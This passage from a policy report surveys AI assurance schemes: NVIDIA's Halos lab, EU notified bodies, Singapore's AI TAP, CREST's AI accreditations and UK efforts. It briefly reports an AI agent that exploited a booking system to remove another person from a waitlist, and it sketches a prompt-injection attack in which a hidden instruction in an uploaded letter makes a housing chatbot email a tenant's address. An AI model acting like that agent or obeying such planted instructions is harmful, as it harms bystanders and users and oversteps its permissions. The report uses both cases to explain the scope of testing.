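There is a good case for letting NVIDIA do this work. Many accidents could start when a robot maker misunderstands how the robot's NVIDIA computer reports a fault, and NVIDIA's engineers, who designed the computer, are well placed to notice the mistake. NVIDIA also doesn't make robots, as Liang (2026) points out in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, so it has less reason to mark down a rival's product than a hospital with its own algorithms does. And it would suffer badly if a robot with an NVIDIA computer injured someone.

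But NVIDIA earns money when its partners' products reach the market. One of the lab's stated purposes is to help its members get certified faster, and NVIDIA's engineers will also help robot makers make technical changes where necessary, according to the Chinese journalist 杨 in *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证*. As at UMass Chan, the same people could advise on a product and then judge it. The standard bars one person from both designing and inspecting an item, which should prevent the worst conflicts as long as NVIDIA counts such help as design.

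NVIDIA's position also depends on the part of the robot it is inspecting. For the parts that Agility designed, NVIDIA is an outsider with a commercial interest. For the IGX Thor computer and the Halos software, NVIDIA is checking a customer's use of its product against its own manual. An inspector who concluded that the robot was unsafe because the manual was wrong would be reporting a fault in NVIDIA's product to NVIDIA's customer.

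The manual can lead inspectors to miss the same faults even if all of them are honest. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply a model from reliability engineering to AI systems that audit other AI systems built from the same components. The arithmetic also fits people who work from the same document. Let γ be the share of faults that everyone misses for a shared reason, such as a gap in the manual. Each person also misses a share q of the remaining faults, independently of the others. The chance that both the designer and one inspector miss a fault is then γ + (1 − γ)q².

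As an invented example, suppose the gap hides 5% of faults, and Agility's designers as a group and each NVIDIA inspector independently miss 20% of the rest. The designers and one inspector would together miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.8%. A second inspector would reduce this to 5.8%, but adding more could never bring it below 5%, because they would all have the same gap in their manual. If the designers instead worked with one outsider who didn't rely on the manual and independently missed 20% of all faults, together they would miss 4.8%.

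The real values are unknown, and outsiders who don't understand the computer might miss far more than 20%. It is sensible to use both, roughly as NVIDIA describes, but this works only if the outside agency does its own checks. NVIDIA offers its reports as supporting evidence for final certification. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, notes that ISO/IEC 17065 lets certifiers rely on evaluations by bodies that aren't independent. A busy certifier could accept NVIDIA's report on the computer and examine only the rest, which would give the robot an independent certificate even though nobody independent had checked one of its most important parts.

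Some of the publicity is unclear about this. ANAB's headline describes the accreditation as "advancing independent assurance", and in 2025 Riccardo Mariani, NVIDIA's vice president of industry safety, said that the integration of partners' technologies would get a "rigorous, independent evaluation". ANAB's check on the lab is independent because ANAB is independent of NVIDIA, but according to ANAB's certificate, the lab's inspections are not independent.

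NVIDIA also stands to gain commercially from Halos certification. A company that uses a competitor's computers can't get certified, so if certification becomes the easiest way to get a robot approved, robot makers will have one more reason to buy NVIDIA's. Liang's headline calls certification a "gateway", which seems about right. NVIDIA's commercial interest doesn't make the inspections bad.

NVIDIA's certificate is for the 2012 edition of the standard and expires on January 2, 2027. Inspection bodies have until March 2029 to move to the new edition. NVIDIA could hardly meet the new requirements for Type A while it supplies the computers inside the products it inspects, so its certificate should read "Type non-A" after the move.

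### From accredited lab to notified body

The EU's AI Act will create some of the demand for outside assessment that CHAI's labs couldn't find. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to show that their systems comply before putting them on the market. In some cases a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose, must carry out the assessment.

An institute such as the one in Katowice would apply to Poland's notifying authority and describe the assessments and types of AI system it wanted to cover. The Act doesn't strictly require accreditation, but an applicant without it has to prove its competence with other documents, and the Commission and the other member states then have two months to object instead of two weeks. The institute would first need a new accreditation scope. Its accreditation as a product certifier is a more natural starting point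 than AB 261, since a notified body examines the developer's quality management system and technical documentation before deciding on a certificate.

A notified body also gets much better access than most of the American labs. If it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it must run its own. When other ways of checking have failed, it can request access to the trained model, including the parameters. The RAISE Act doesn't give the scientists at New York's centre that right.

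The independence rules for notified bodies are closer to Type A than to NVIDIA's Type C. A notified body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy that would conflict with its judgement. This could be awkward for research institutes, because their expertise in assessing AI often comes from projects that would disqualify them. A network that builds AI for hospitals and factories would have to give up some of that work or put its assessors in a separate legal entity.

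Notified bodies may also have fewer customers than the term "high-risk" suggests, because the Act lets developers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring and deciding on welfare benefits. The main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where a developer needs a notified body unless it has fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, goes through the product's existing procedure, with the Act's requirements added.

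Customers will also come later than the Act first planned. Amendments in 2026 moved the obligations for systems listed by use from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Labs gain time to develop methods and hire people, but a lab that expanded in 2025 to meet the original date now has to pay its assessors for another 16 months with little compulsory work for them. A state institute with other income can probably wait, but a small specialist firm may not be able to, so the delay could leave the market to large certification companies.

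The Act provides another role that may suit public research labs better. The Commission is to designate Union AI testing support structures, which work for public authorities. They test AI systems when market surveillance authorities ask, develop new testing methods, and give independent technical advice. For instance, if a regulator suspected that a benefits system discriminated against some applicants, it could ask one of these labs to test the system instead of relying on the developer's figures.

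In such a case the developer would not choose the tester or be its customer. The work also includes inventing methods, which researchers like to do. It would be unwise for one lab to play both roles for the same product, because a lab that had certified a system for its developer would be checking its own decision if a regulator later asked it to investigate.

### Luxembourg's shared testing tools

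These bodies all need good tests, and it would be wasteful for each to write its own. Luxembourg offers one way to share them. On June 10, 2026, the country's AI Factory, a programme that helps companies adopt AI, released the AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator, according to the University of Luxembourg's *New open-source tool accelerates testing for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2026). The university's security and reliability centre developed it with the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST), a research organisation.

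The user picks tests, controls and data sets from a catalogue to suit the AI system's purpose and the rules that apply to it. The software then builds a testing environment with a dashboard, a report generator and tamper-proof evidence for auditors. It is open source and can run on an organisation's own computers, so a bank, for example, wouldn't have to send customer data to an outside lab. Despite its name, it is not one of the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out systems under an authority's supervision.

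LIST had already run its own sandbox for several years, and used it with a bank, the City of Luxembourg and the French AI developer Mistral. Francesco Ferrero, who leads its work on AI, says the experience showed that "rigorous, independent AI testing is achievable in practice". That may be true of tests LIST ran itself, but the Configurator is meant to let any organisation set up its own. When a bank tests its own system, the assessment is first-party, however good the software is. Tamper-proof evidence can show that nobody altered the results afterwards, but it can't rule out that the bank picked the wrong tests, or ran them ten times and kept the best result.

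The tool would be more valuable if an accredited lab used it. The Katowice institute could take one test from the catalogue, freeze its version, validate it for a particular use and ask the Polish Centre for Accreditation to add it to the institute's scope of accreditation. Labs in other countries could then rely on much of that validation, though each would still have to prove that it could run the test properly. They would spend less to enter AI testing than if they started from nothing, and regulators in one country could understand a report from another.

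The Configurator's developers hope that regulators, researchers, certifiers and companies across Europe will build it up together, and several pilots are under way. Someone needs to maintain the shared catalogue, because if every contributor can revise a test, labs will soon be running different versions under the same name. Companies will also want to contribute tests that suit their own products. The university centre has worked with banks since 2017 and is helping to assess AI systems at the National Bank of Greece. This experience is useful, but it is also a good reason for someone other than the centre's partners to decide which tests to accept.

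## Singapore and CREST: accrediting firms that test AI

Shared tests like Luxembourg's still require competent testers, and a city buying a chatbot can't easily tell which firms qualify. ISO/IEC 17025 is hard to apply to much of this work. In 2026 two organisations began accrediting testers against their own requirements. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation accredits firms that test AI applications. CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity companies, accredits firms that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses.

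Neither is a national accreditation body like UKAS or ANAB. Singapore also has a national body, which runs a separate programme for the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001, according to Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). A Singaporean company that advertises "AI accreditation" could therefore mean accreditation to test AI or accreditation under the ISO/IEC 42001 programme.

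### From application to renewal

The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), created the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP). It did so because nobody had clearly defined what makes an AI testing firm qualified and businesses struggled to find capable ones, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026). The government announced the programme in May 2026 and launched it on October 14. Five firms had qualified by then: PwC Singapore, AIDX Tech, Resaro, Vulcan and Knovel Engineering (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026).

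An applicant must be a company that sells technical testing of generative AI applications as a service. Selling testing software isn't enough, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The foundation then assesses the testing service and the company that provides it.

To assess the service, the foundation checks the specific tests a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on large language models. A firm that says it can measure how often a housing chatbot invents rules would presumably have to show its method and some results. Accreditation then applies to a documented scope and set of risks. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, stressed at the launch that an accredited firm can't necessarily test every type of AI system.

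The foundation assesses the company on four criteria. The company must be in good standing, which means having a relevant track record and a commitment to business activity in Singapore. It must also have sustainable finances and the operational capacity to deliver the work, and the business scope it declares must match what it can actually do. These checks would matter to the city because if the firm went bankrupt a few months after testing the chatbot, nobody would be left to explain the report or repeat the test on the next version.

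Applicants pay nothing. Accreditation lasts 12 months, compared with the four-year cycle of the labs in Katowice. The shorter term suits a field in which methods may be out of date within a year. To renew, a firm has to apply, show that it is still competent and meet any requirements the foundation has added.

IMDA gave an example of how quickly AI tests date. On the day of the launch, it also released a starter kit for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports Ng's description of an agent that was asked to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the customer got a place might well have counted this as a success. The new kit has testers also check which tools the agent used,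 what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. A firm that is excellent at grading chatbot answers may have no experience with these checks, so anyone buying an agent should first read the scope of the testing firm's accreditation.

### What accreditation does not guarantee

The foundation says accreditation doesn't guarantee or certify that a tested AI system is completely safe. An accredited firm's assessment covers a defined set of risks at one point in time. It doesn't cover later changes to the system, risks that emerge afterwards, differences between the tested and deployed versions, or problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' software. The buyer is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

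Those exclusions matter a great deal for the housing chatbot. A firm might test it in isolation and find few faults. If the city then connected it to a tenant database run by another supplier, a tenant could find a way to make it read out a neighbour's file, even though the firm's report was accurate and its accreditation deserved. The city could reduce this risk by asking the firm to test the connected system, provided that this fell within the firm's accredited scope.

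### The pilot behind the programme

Before it started accrediting testers, the AI Verify Foundation watched them at work in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which it launched with IMDA in February 2025. The pilot paired specialist testing firms with organisations that were deploying generative AI applications. Testing ran from March to May, and the foundation says more than 100 people from over 30 organisations took part.

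They tested applications rather than the underlying models. The housing chatbot is an application whose developer may have rented the language model from another company and added instructions, a collection of housing regulations and software to search them. A model that does well on general tests can still fail here if the search returns a regulation the city has repealed.

Testing of this kind is probably expensive, because each application may need its own questions and data, which would keep a firm from selling the same test repeatedly. The pilot collected volunteers' experiences but didn't establish which testers were good. That would have required applications with known faults.

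A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed the pilot. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that advises junior doctors at Changi General Hospital on diagnosis and doses. Vulcan tested a Thai company's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters, which is how some employees presumably type.

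Four of the five firms that later received accreditation did nine of the sandbox's latest 13 tests. The foundation could judge them partly on work it had seen, which is better evidence than an application form, but it was also assessing firms it already knew and had promoted at its own events. Ng has invited more firms to apply, and it will be easier to tell how demanding the programme is once the foundation has assessed one it has never worked with.

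### Could a university lab qualify?

A university lab probably could not be accredited as things stand. The foundation doesn't explicitly exclude universities, but it describes applicants as companies that offer a business service, and most of its checks assume the applicant is one. A research group funded by grants may have no customers, no accounts separate from the university's and no declared business scope. New York's NYCAIRR would fail nearly every check. UMass Chan's lab, which charges companies for tests, comes closer to qualifying, but it would need to commit to doing business in Singapore.

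A university could get around this by setting up a company. The accreditation would then belong to the company and would not cover the professors' other work. The company would also need paying clients to pass the financial check, and might become as reluctant as any other firm to displease them.

One university medical school, Nanyang Technological University's Lee Kong Chian School of Medicine, took part in the sandbox as a customer. Knovel Engineering tested the school's voicebot, which trains students in empathy and in deciding which patients to treat first.

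Buyers reasonably want a supplier that will still be operating next year, but the rules give Singapore no simple way to recognise a university group that could do excellent tests and doesn't want to run a business. A second category, for labs that test on behalf of public authorities, would solve this without weakening the checks on companies.

### A standard for benchmarks and red teams

IMDA's starter kit is national guidance, so buyers in other countries have no particular reason to trust a report based on it. Singapore is therefore promoting an international document, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. Benchmarking means giving a system a fixed set of tasks and scoring the results, as with the 2,000 housing questions. The proposal builds on the starter kit and the sandbox, and is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise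 Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

Two labs can both say they "red-teamed" a chatbot even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other a month. Common rules for designing tests, interpreting results and documenting the work would let Singapore compare their reports.

The document is still at an early stage. The vote on the original proposal closed in June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). ISO lists the project as an approved work item at stage 20.00, meaning the responsible committee has registered it and a working group has prepared a draft. National bodies still have to agree on the text, so no lab can yet claim to follow the standard.

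The project is for a technical specification, as the title of BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* also shows, although Singapore's press release calls it "the first international standard of its kind". ISO generally uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing. This one covers only systems that take a text prompt and answer in text, so it would exclude at least part of the medical school's voicebot and much of what an agent does between receiving a request and reporting back.

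MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, is contributing to the work and says the central question is what makes a benchmark useful. Its experience should help, but a definition that suited its own benchmarks would make them easier to sell or promote, so the committee also needs members who don't make benchmarks.

### Two CREST accreditations with similar names

CREST's background is in penetration testing, in which a firm attacks a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. It launched two AI accreditations within a month of each other, and buyers could easily confuse them.

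The first, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, is an optional addition to CREST's existing penetration-testing accreditation, for firms that use AI in their own work. CREST opened applications on July 28, 2026. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, reports that its research had found that 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI, and that clients wanted evidence that the providers governed it properly. A bank might reasonably worry that a tester's AI tool will enter systems it has no permission to attack. Poireault (2026), in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, named the first ten providers on September 3, including ImmuniWeb, Packetlabs and Closed Door Security.

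The second, Security Testing of AI, is for firms that test other people's AI systems. CREST launched it on August 25, as Tarre (2026) reported in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*. A firm that tries to trick a bank's chatbot into revealing another customer's balance would want this accreditation, while a firm that uses AI to look for security flaws in the bank's website would want the July one.

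The July cohort's accreditation is not evidence that its ten firms are good at attacking chatbots, though they may be very good at it. CREST has more than one AI accreditation, so a buyer who hears that a supplier has "CREST's AI accreditation" should ask which one it is.

### What CREST assesses

CREST's August standard requires testers to treat the whole system as the target, including the model's instructions, the documents it searches, its memory, the tools it can use and any other systems that its answers affect. For example, a landlord might upload a letter with a hidden instruction to the housing chatbot. The chatbot follows the instruction, looks up a tenant's address and emails it to the landlord. The model, the database and the email software may each work as designed, so a firm that tests them separately could miss the attack.

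This makes CREST's accreditation stronger than AI TAP on connections between systems, at least on paper. But it is narrower in another way, because security testers check whether an attacker can misuse the chatbot, and a secure chatbot can still give tenants wrong advice in Spanish. To test the advice, the city would need a firm with a suitable scope under AI TAP, or one with other evidence that it can measure accuracy.

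CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its testers, its methods and tools, and its governance and quality controls. It also assesses how the firm identifies risks specific to AI and what evidence the firm requires before reaching a conclusion. Firms do not have to be CREST members to apply, but they must hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

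CREST's accreditation team reviews the application within six weeks, and a firm that falls short may resubmit once, according to CREST's *Membership FAQs*. An organisation that doesn't sell cybersecurity services, such as one that does research, can join as a "Community Supporter". This status isn't accreditation, but a university group might find it useful for contacts.

### What it costs

The price depends mostly on whether a firm already belongs to CREST. The pre-tax figures below come from CREST's *Annual membership options and fee structures* and assume the cheapest subscription.

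| | New member with revenue under £1 million | Existing member accredited for penetration testing |
|---|---|---|
| Application, penetration testing | £1,500 | – |
| Application, Security Testing of AI | £500 | £500 |
| Joining fee | £1,500 | – |
| Annual subscription | £7,500 | already paying |
| Added cost in the first year | £11,000 | £500 |

The largest new members pay £25,000 to join, and the most expensive listed subscription is £26,500 a year. Small businesses based in lower-income countries get a 50% discount.

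An established security company can easily afford £500, but £11,000 is a real expense for a specialist with four employees that tests only AI. The specialist must also qualify in conventional penetration testing, which it may never intend to sell. There is a good argument for that requirement, since many attacks on AI systems go through ordinary software, but it will probably keep out some people who understand language models very well and networks only moderately.

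Fees also give CREST a reason to be lenient. It keeps the application fees whatever it decides, but a new member pays the joining fee and subscription only if it is accepted, so rejecting the small firm in the table costs CREST £9,000 in the first year. The AI Verify Foundation's reason to be lenient is political rather than financial. It has promised to build "a pipeline of competent testing firms", and a programme that rejected most applicants would look like a failure to the government that launched it. Neither pressure proves that standards are low, and both organisations could address the suspicion by publishing how many applicants they reject.

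### Evidence of skill

CREST relies heavily on documents. Applicants choose the evidence that best shows how they work and remove clients' names from it. CREST doesn't generally require certificates for individual testers, though some of its schemes do. In an older set of answers, CREST said it wants to see a firm's procedures and templates partly so it can check them against the firm's conduct if somebody complains later. Documents are useful for that, but less useful for distinguishing a talented red team from a mediocre one with careful paperwork.

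AI TAP's technical check seems to assess a firm's testing work more directly, because the foundation examines particular tests and wants "clear evidence and reasonable proof of findings". The foundation hasn't published the scores or described what would make a firm fail, so outsiders can't tell how hard the check is to pass.

Neither scheme is known to use proficiency testing, which would be the most direct evidence of a firm's ability. The foundation could build a chatbot with 20 planted faults and give every applicant a week to test it. If one firm found 17 and another found six, buyers would learn more from that than from the firms' procedures. The faults would have to change every year because applicants would talk to one another, and firms might get better at finding planted faults than real ones. But with five accredited firms the exercise would be cheap, and the sandbox has already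 given the foundation many realistic applications to copy.

### Independence

None of AI TAP's published criteria concerns independence from the companies whose systems a firm tests, though participants seem to assume that accreditation covers it. At the foundation's event in May, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation lets testers prove that "we are competent, there is independence, there is a consistent process". The criteria support the claims about competence and process, but on independence the foundation checks only that a firm can survive financially, which may make it less desperate to please any one client.

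This could matter for a firm like PwC, which sells both consulting and testing. One team might advise an insurer on building a chatbot and another might test it. AI TAP's criteria wouldn't prevent this, though PwC's own rules may well do so.

The requirements reported for CREST's August accreditation don't include independence from the developer either. Members do have to follow CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024), which covers the basic principles of business practice and ethics. CREST has put more visible effort into keeping its own decisions independent. This is necessary because its member companies elect its council, according to its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026), and those companies compete with the applicants. Only the accreditation team can read an applicant's answers for assessment, so a rival on the council can't see how the firm works or vote on whether to admit it.

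Under both schemes, the developer can still choose and pay its tester. It can therefore pick the most lenient accredited firm, although accreditation may stop it from hiring an incompetent one.

### When an accredited firm does bad work

In Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, presents its detailed complaints procedure as the main advantage of formal accreditation over voluntary promises. Suppose the city hires an accredited firm that charges for two weeks of testing and does two days. The city must first try to settle the matter with the firm. If that fails, it can complain to CREST, but only if the tender or contract mentioned the firm's CREST status.

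Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), the head of governance investigates complaints and the chief executive oversees the work. They compare what the firm did with the code of conduct and with what it promised in its application, and they can demand evidence and interview staff. The firm may respond to a first report before CREST finalizes its recommendations. CREST can bring in outside experts if both the city and the firm accept them. CREST expects to deal with most complaints within eight weeks.

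In serious cases CREST can suspend or remove the firm. The firm may then appeal to CREST's international council, which represents CREST's members. The managers who made the original decision are CREST employees and take no part in the appeal. Council members may be strict with a firm that embarrasses their industry, or sympathetic because they can imagine being in its place.

The procedure has two larger gaps. CREST keeps the details of complaints confidential, so a firm's next client may never hear of one that ended in a promise to improve. Only clients, potential clients and CREST itself can start a complaint, so a tenant who lost benefits because the testers missed an obvious fault would have to persuade the city to complain. The city might then have to admit that it had bought a faulty chatbot.

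Even without a complaint, members resubmit their policies to CREST every year, and CREST may fully reassess them every three years, according to its *Company Complaints Handing Process*.

The AI Verify Foundation's description of AI TAP includes no complaints procedure and no rule for withdrawing accreditation early. The foundation may have put such terms in its agreements with the five firms, but a dissatisfied client wouldn't know the terms or whom to contact. The only published safeguard is the yearly renewal, so a firm that lost its best testers a month after the launch could presumably keep its accreditation until the autumn of 2027.

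## The United Kingdom: building an assurance profession and a measurement centre

Singapore and CREST both accredit firms. The British government also considered accrediting firms, but decided to start with the people who work in them. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to help buyers tell good assessors from bad ones.

Suppose a British council wants an audit of its housing chatbot. If the government professionalises the field, the council can look for an individual auditor who has earned a certificate or joined a register. If certifiers approve assurance processes, it can look for a firm whose method of auditing for bias, for example, carries a quality mark. If UKAS accredits assurance firms, it can look for one that UKAS has found competent, impartial and consistent. None of these would show that the chatbot works, because the government's plan does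 not include certifying AI products.

### What was wrong with the market

The roadmap is partly industrial policy. The government counted 524 companies in British AI assurance, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thinks that figure could pass £18.8 billion by 2035, an almost nineteen-fold increase, if barriers to adopting AI fall. In BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, Sue Daley of techUK, the technology trade association, expects at most six-fold growth over a decade. Either forecast gives ministers a reason to want more assessors quickly, but not necessarily strict ones.

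Buyers had little information to rely on. In September 2025, some practitioners held certificates, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation, and the UK government found their quality difficult to judge. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report, which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Firms also struggled to hire people who knew enough about machine learning, law and governance. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, found that firms mostly trained their own auditors, because outside courses cost too much or had little practical use. Two people with the same job title may therefore have learned quite different things.

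A developer might refuse to show an auditor its training data, to protect trade secrets, or might hand over far more than the auditor needed, because nobody had worked out what each kind of audit requires. The government plans guidelines on what to share, and it promised only to "explore levers" for putting them into practice. Guidelines would help a willing developer and an auditor agree on terms, but they wouldn't give the auditor anything like an EU notified body's right to request the model.

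### Why people came first

The government opposed certifying processes mostly for practical reasons. Approval can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, it took an average of six months to a year. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method might cover only a small part of the job. And a certificate might lead people to think that experts agreed on a method when they didn't.

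UKAS needs standards to assess firms against before it can accredit them, and there were too few. The services on sale varied too much for one set of requirements.

Professionalisation looked more promising because it could build on existing professional bodies and give buyers some confidence in a firm's staff. The government's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard of competence and recognises different specialisms. Even so, the government thought it might be too early to set up a regulated professional body for AI assurance. It wanted a code of ethics and a skills framework first, then perhaps a certificate or register, possibly starting with AI auditors.

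Certifying people also risks false consensus. If experts disagree about how to test a chatbot for bias, they will also disagree about the right answers in an exam on the subject. The government's decision to start with people is still defensible, because a person can quickly learn a better method, while a firm may have to get its process certified again. A register could also start with rules of conduct that don't depend on any testing method, such as requiring auditors to disclose who pays them.

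Registering individuals would suit universities better than Singapore's scheme does. A professor could join a register without setting up a company, winning clients or proving that a research group has sustainable finances. But if the developer pays a registered auditor's employer, the auditor may have to choose between following the code of ethics and pleasing the firm's best client. A voluntary code offers little protection to an auditor who follows it.

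### The consortium's first year

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan chairs it. The other founding members are UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts.

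BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year:

- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- a framework of the skills that assurance work requires
- a statement of the information that different types of audit need
- recommendations on data standards and on making British qualifications work abroad
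- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether to certify people or register them

In the government's usage, certification involves learning a subject and earning a qualification in it, while a registration body checks someone's existing skills and experience against professional standards. The body can also remove people from its register, which is probably the more useful power when an auditor misbehaves.

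Neither the code nor the skills framework seems to be out yet. On November 30, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) still described the consortium as working on the profession. Buckley, who runs techUK's AI assurance programme, was introducing a paper that asks the government to support "flexible certification pathways" and to treat procurement staff as people who make decisions about AI governance. The second request is sensible because most operators of essential services buy their AI instead of building it, and a register will have little effect if buyers don't ask for qualified auditors.

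In September, BCS deputy president Emma Logan told a conference in Edinburgh that AI assurance had reached the point at which other fields set up professional standards and independent scrutiny. O'Sullivan (2026) reported the speech in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*. Logan compared AI assurance with medicine, law and engineering. She also cited a BCS survey in which 35% of members called AI the biggest skills gap, and four in five wanted recognised ethical training or certification.

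The survey is weak support for an assurance profession. It asked BCS members, who had already chosen to join a professional body, and the skills they mentioned included building AI agents and automating processes. BCS also has an interest, because it already campaigns for AI practitioners to register professionally and would be an obvious organisation to run the register. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but somebody other than BCS should decide who runs the register.

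Other members have similar interests. BSI sells certification and algorithm audits, and techUK's members, including AI developers, advise the consortium on what information auditors need. One of the independent experts, Adam Leon Smith, also runs a company that helps AI developers comply with EU law. Experts with no such ties would be hard to find in a field this small, but the consortium could more easily give a few seats to people affected by AI decisions, such as tenants or patients. Among the founding members, the Ada Lovelace Institute comes closest to representing them.

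### UKAS and the certifiers

When the roadmap came out, UKAS was already running a pilot to accredit the bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. Seven certifiers were close to finishing and 12 more had applied, and UKAS was observing auditors at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. Watching an audit is better evidence of skill than reading the firm's procedures, though auditors tend to be more careful when an assessor is present.

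BSI (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had become the first certifier with this accreditation from UKAS. ISOQAR had it by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). LRQA also has it.

UKAS bases the accreditation on ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to the AI Standards Hub, the AI supplement to that standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to any body that certifies AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, puts the two standards side by side in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which makes it fairly easy to see how they would work in practice.

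A certifier that audits the chatbot's developer for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not also sell the developer advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Nor may it carry out the developer's internal audits, even under the name "assessments". These rules are much stricter than anything in Singapore's published criteria.

Before the audit, the certifier must ask what the developer will refuse to show, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't audit properly without this material, it must tell the developer that the audit can't go ahead until they agree on access. The rule's weakness is that the certifier makes this decision and earns nothing if the audit doesn't happen.

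Each auditor needs a university-level education or its equivalent, four years' experience in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of training in auditing AI management systems and recent practice in auditing any kind of management system. Someone with little AI experience could qualify, such as a person who spent three years handling data-protection requests and one year on an AI project, although the team as a whole must understand the technology it is auditing. To lead a team, an auditor must have taken part in at least three audits under someone who already knows ISO/IEC 42001. Very few people did in 2025, so the standard temporarily accepts information-security audits instead.

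Finally, the certificate must state that it doesn't authorise product labelling. The developer can advertise that its management system is certified but can't put the certifier's mark on the chatbot. A council that reads the whole certificate should therefore not mistake it for a test result.

In August 2026 UKAS extended its work from certifiers to individuals. PECB (2026), a company that trains and certifies professionals, announced that UKAS had accredited its certificates for people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001 management systems. This partly fills the gap that the government found in 2025. Kalkar and colleagues' finding that there is no established way to certify AI evaluators still holds, because someone who is good at auditing a company's procedures may not know how to test a model.

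### What a measurement institute can add

NPL is Britain's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. The government is paying it £10.5 million, before tax, to run a Centre for AI Measurement from April 2026 to March 2030, according to the contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). NPL held the official launch at its site in Teddington, west London, on November 10.

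The money comes to about £2.6 million a year. It appears to take up most of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund that the government announced in the roadmap, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026. Firms that hoped for grants may have to get them through NPL, which offered to tell launch guests about future funding.

An auditor could run the 2,000 questions on the housing chatbot as well as NPL could, and probably knows more about housing, but lacks an agreed way to measure accuracy. When a shop weighs apples, its scales have been compared with a set of weights, those weights with better ones, and so on up to a national standard, with a known uncertainty at every step. Metrologists call this chain of comparisons traceability. Chatbots have no equivalent of the kilogram, so two careful auditors can report different accuracy for the same chatbot without either having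 made a mistake.

They might be measuring different things. Suppose the chatbot tells a tenant correctly how to appeal but leaves out the deadline. One auditor marks the answer right because everything in it is true, and another marks it wrong because the tenant will miss the appeal. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists methods for "defining what is being measured" as part of the centre's work. An auditor can choose a definition for one client but can't require competing auditors to use it.

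Once there is a definition, a measurement institute can develop a reference method, a carefully studied procedure that others use to check their cheaper ones. For the chatbot, three housing lawyers might independently grade 300 answers and resolve their disagreements. This would cost too much for routine work, but a lab that uses an AI model for grading could have it grade the same 300 answers, then compare the results to see how often the model is wrong and whether it grades too high or too low.

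The institute can also work out how uncertain a result is. The chatbot's 81% score in Spanish has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points from the sampling of 2,000 questions alone. Metrologists would list this and the other causes of error in an uncertainty budget. In the example below, the first figure comes from the standard formula and the others are invented.

| Cause of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty (points) | Squared |
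|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Disagreement between graders | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Wording of the questions | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| Variation from day to day | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Combined | √8.02 = 2.83 | 8.02 |

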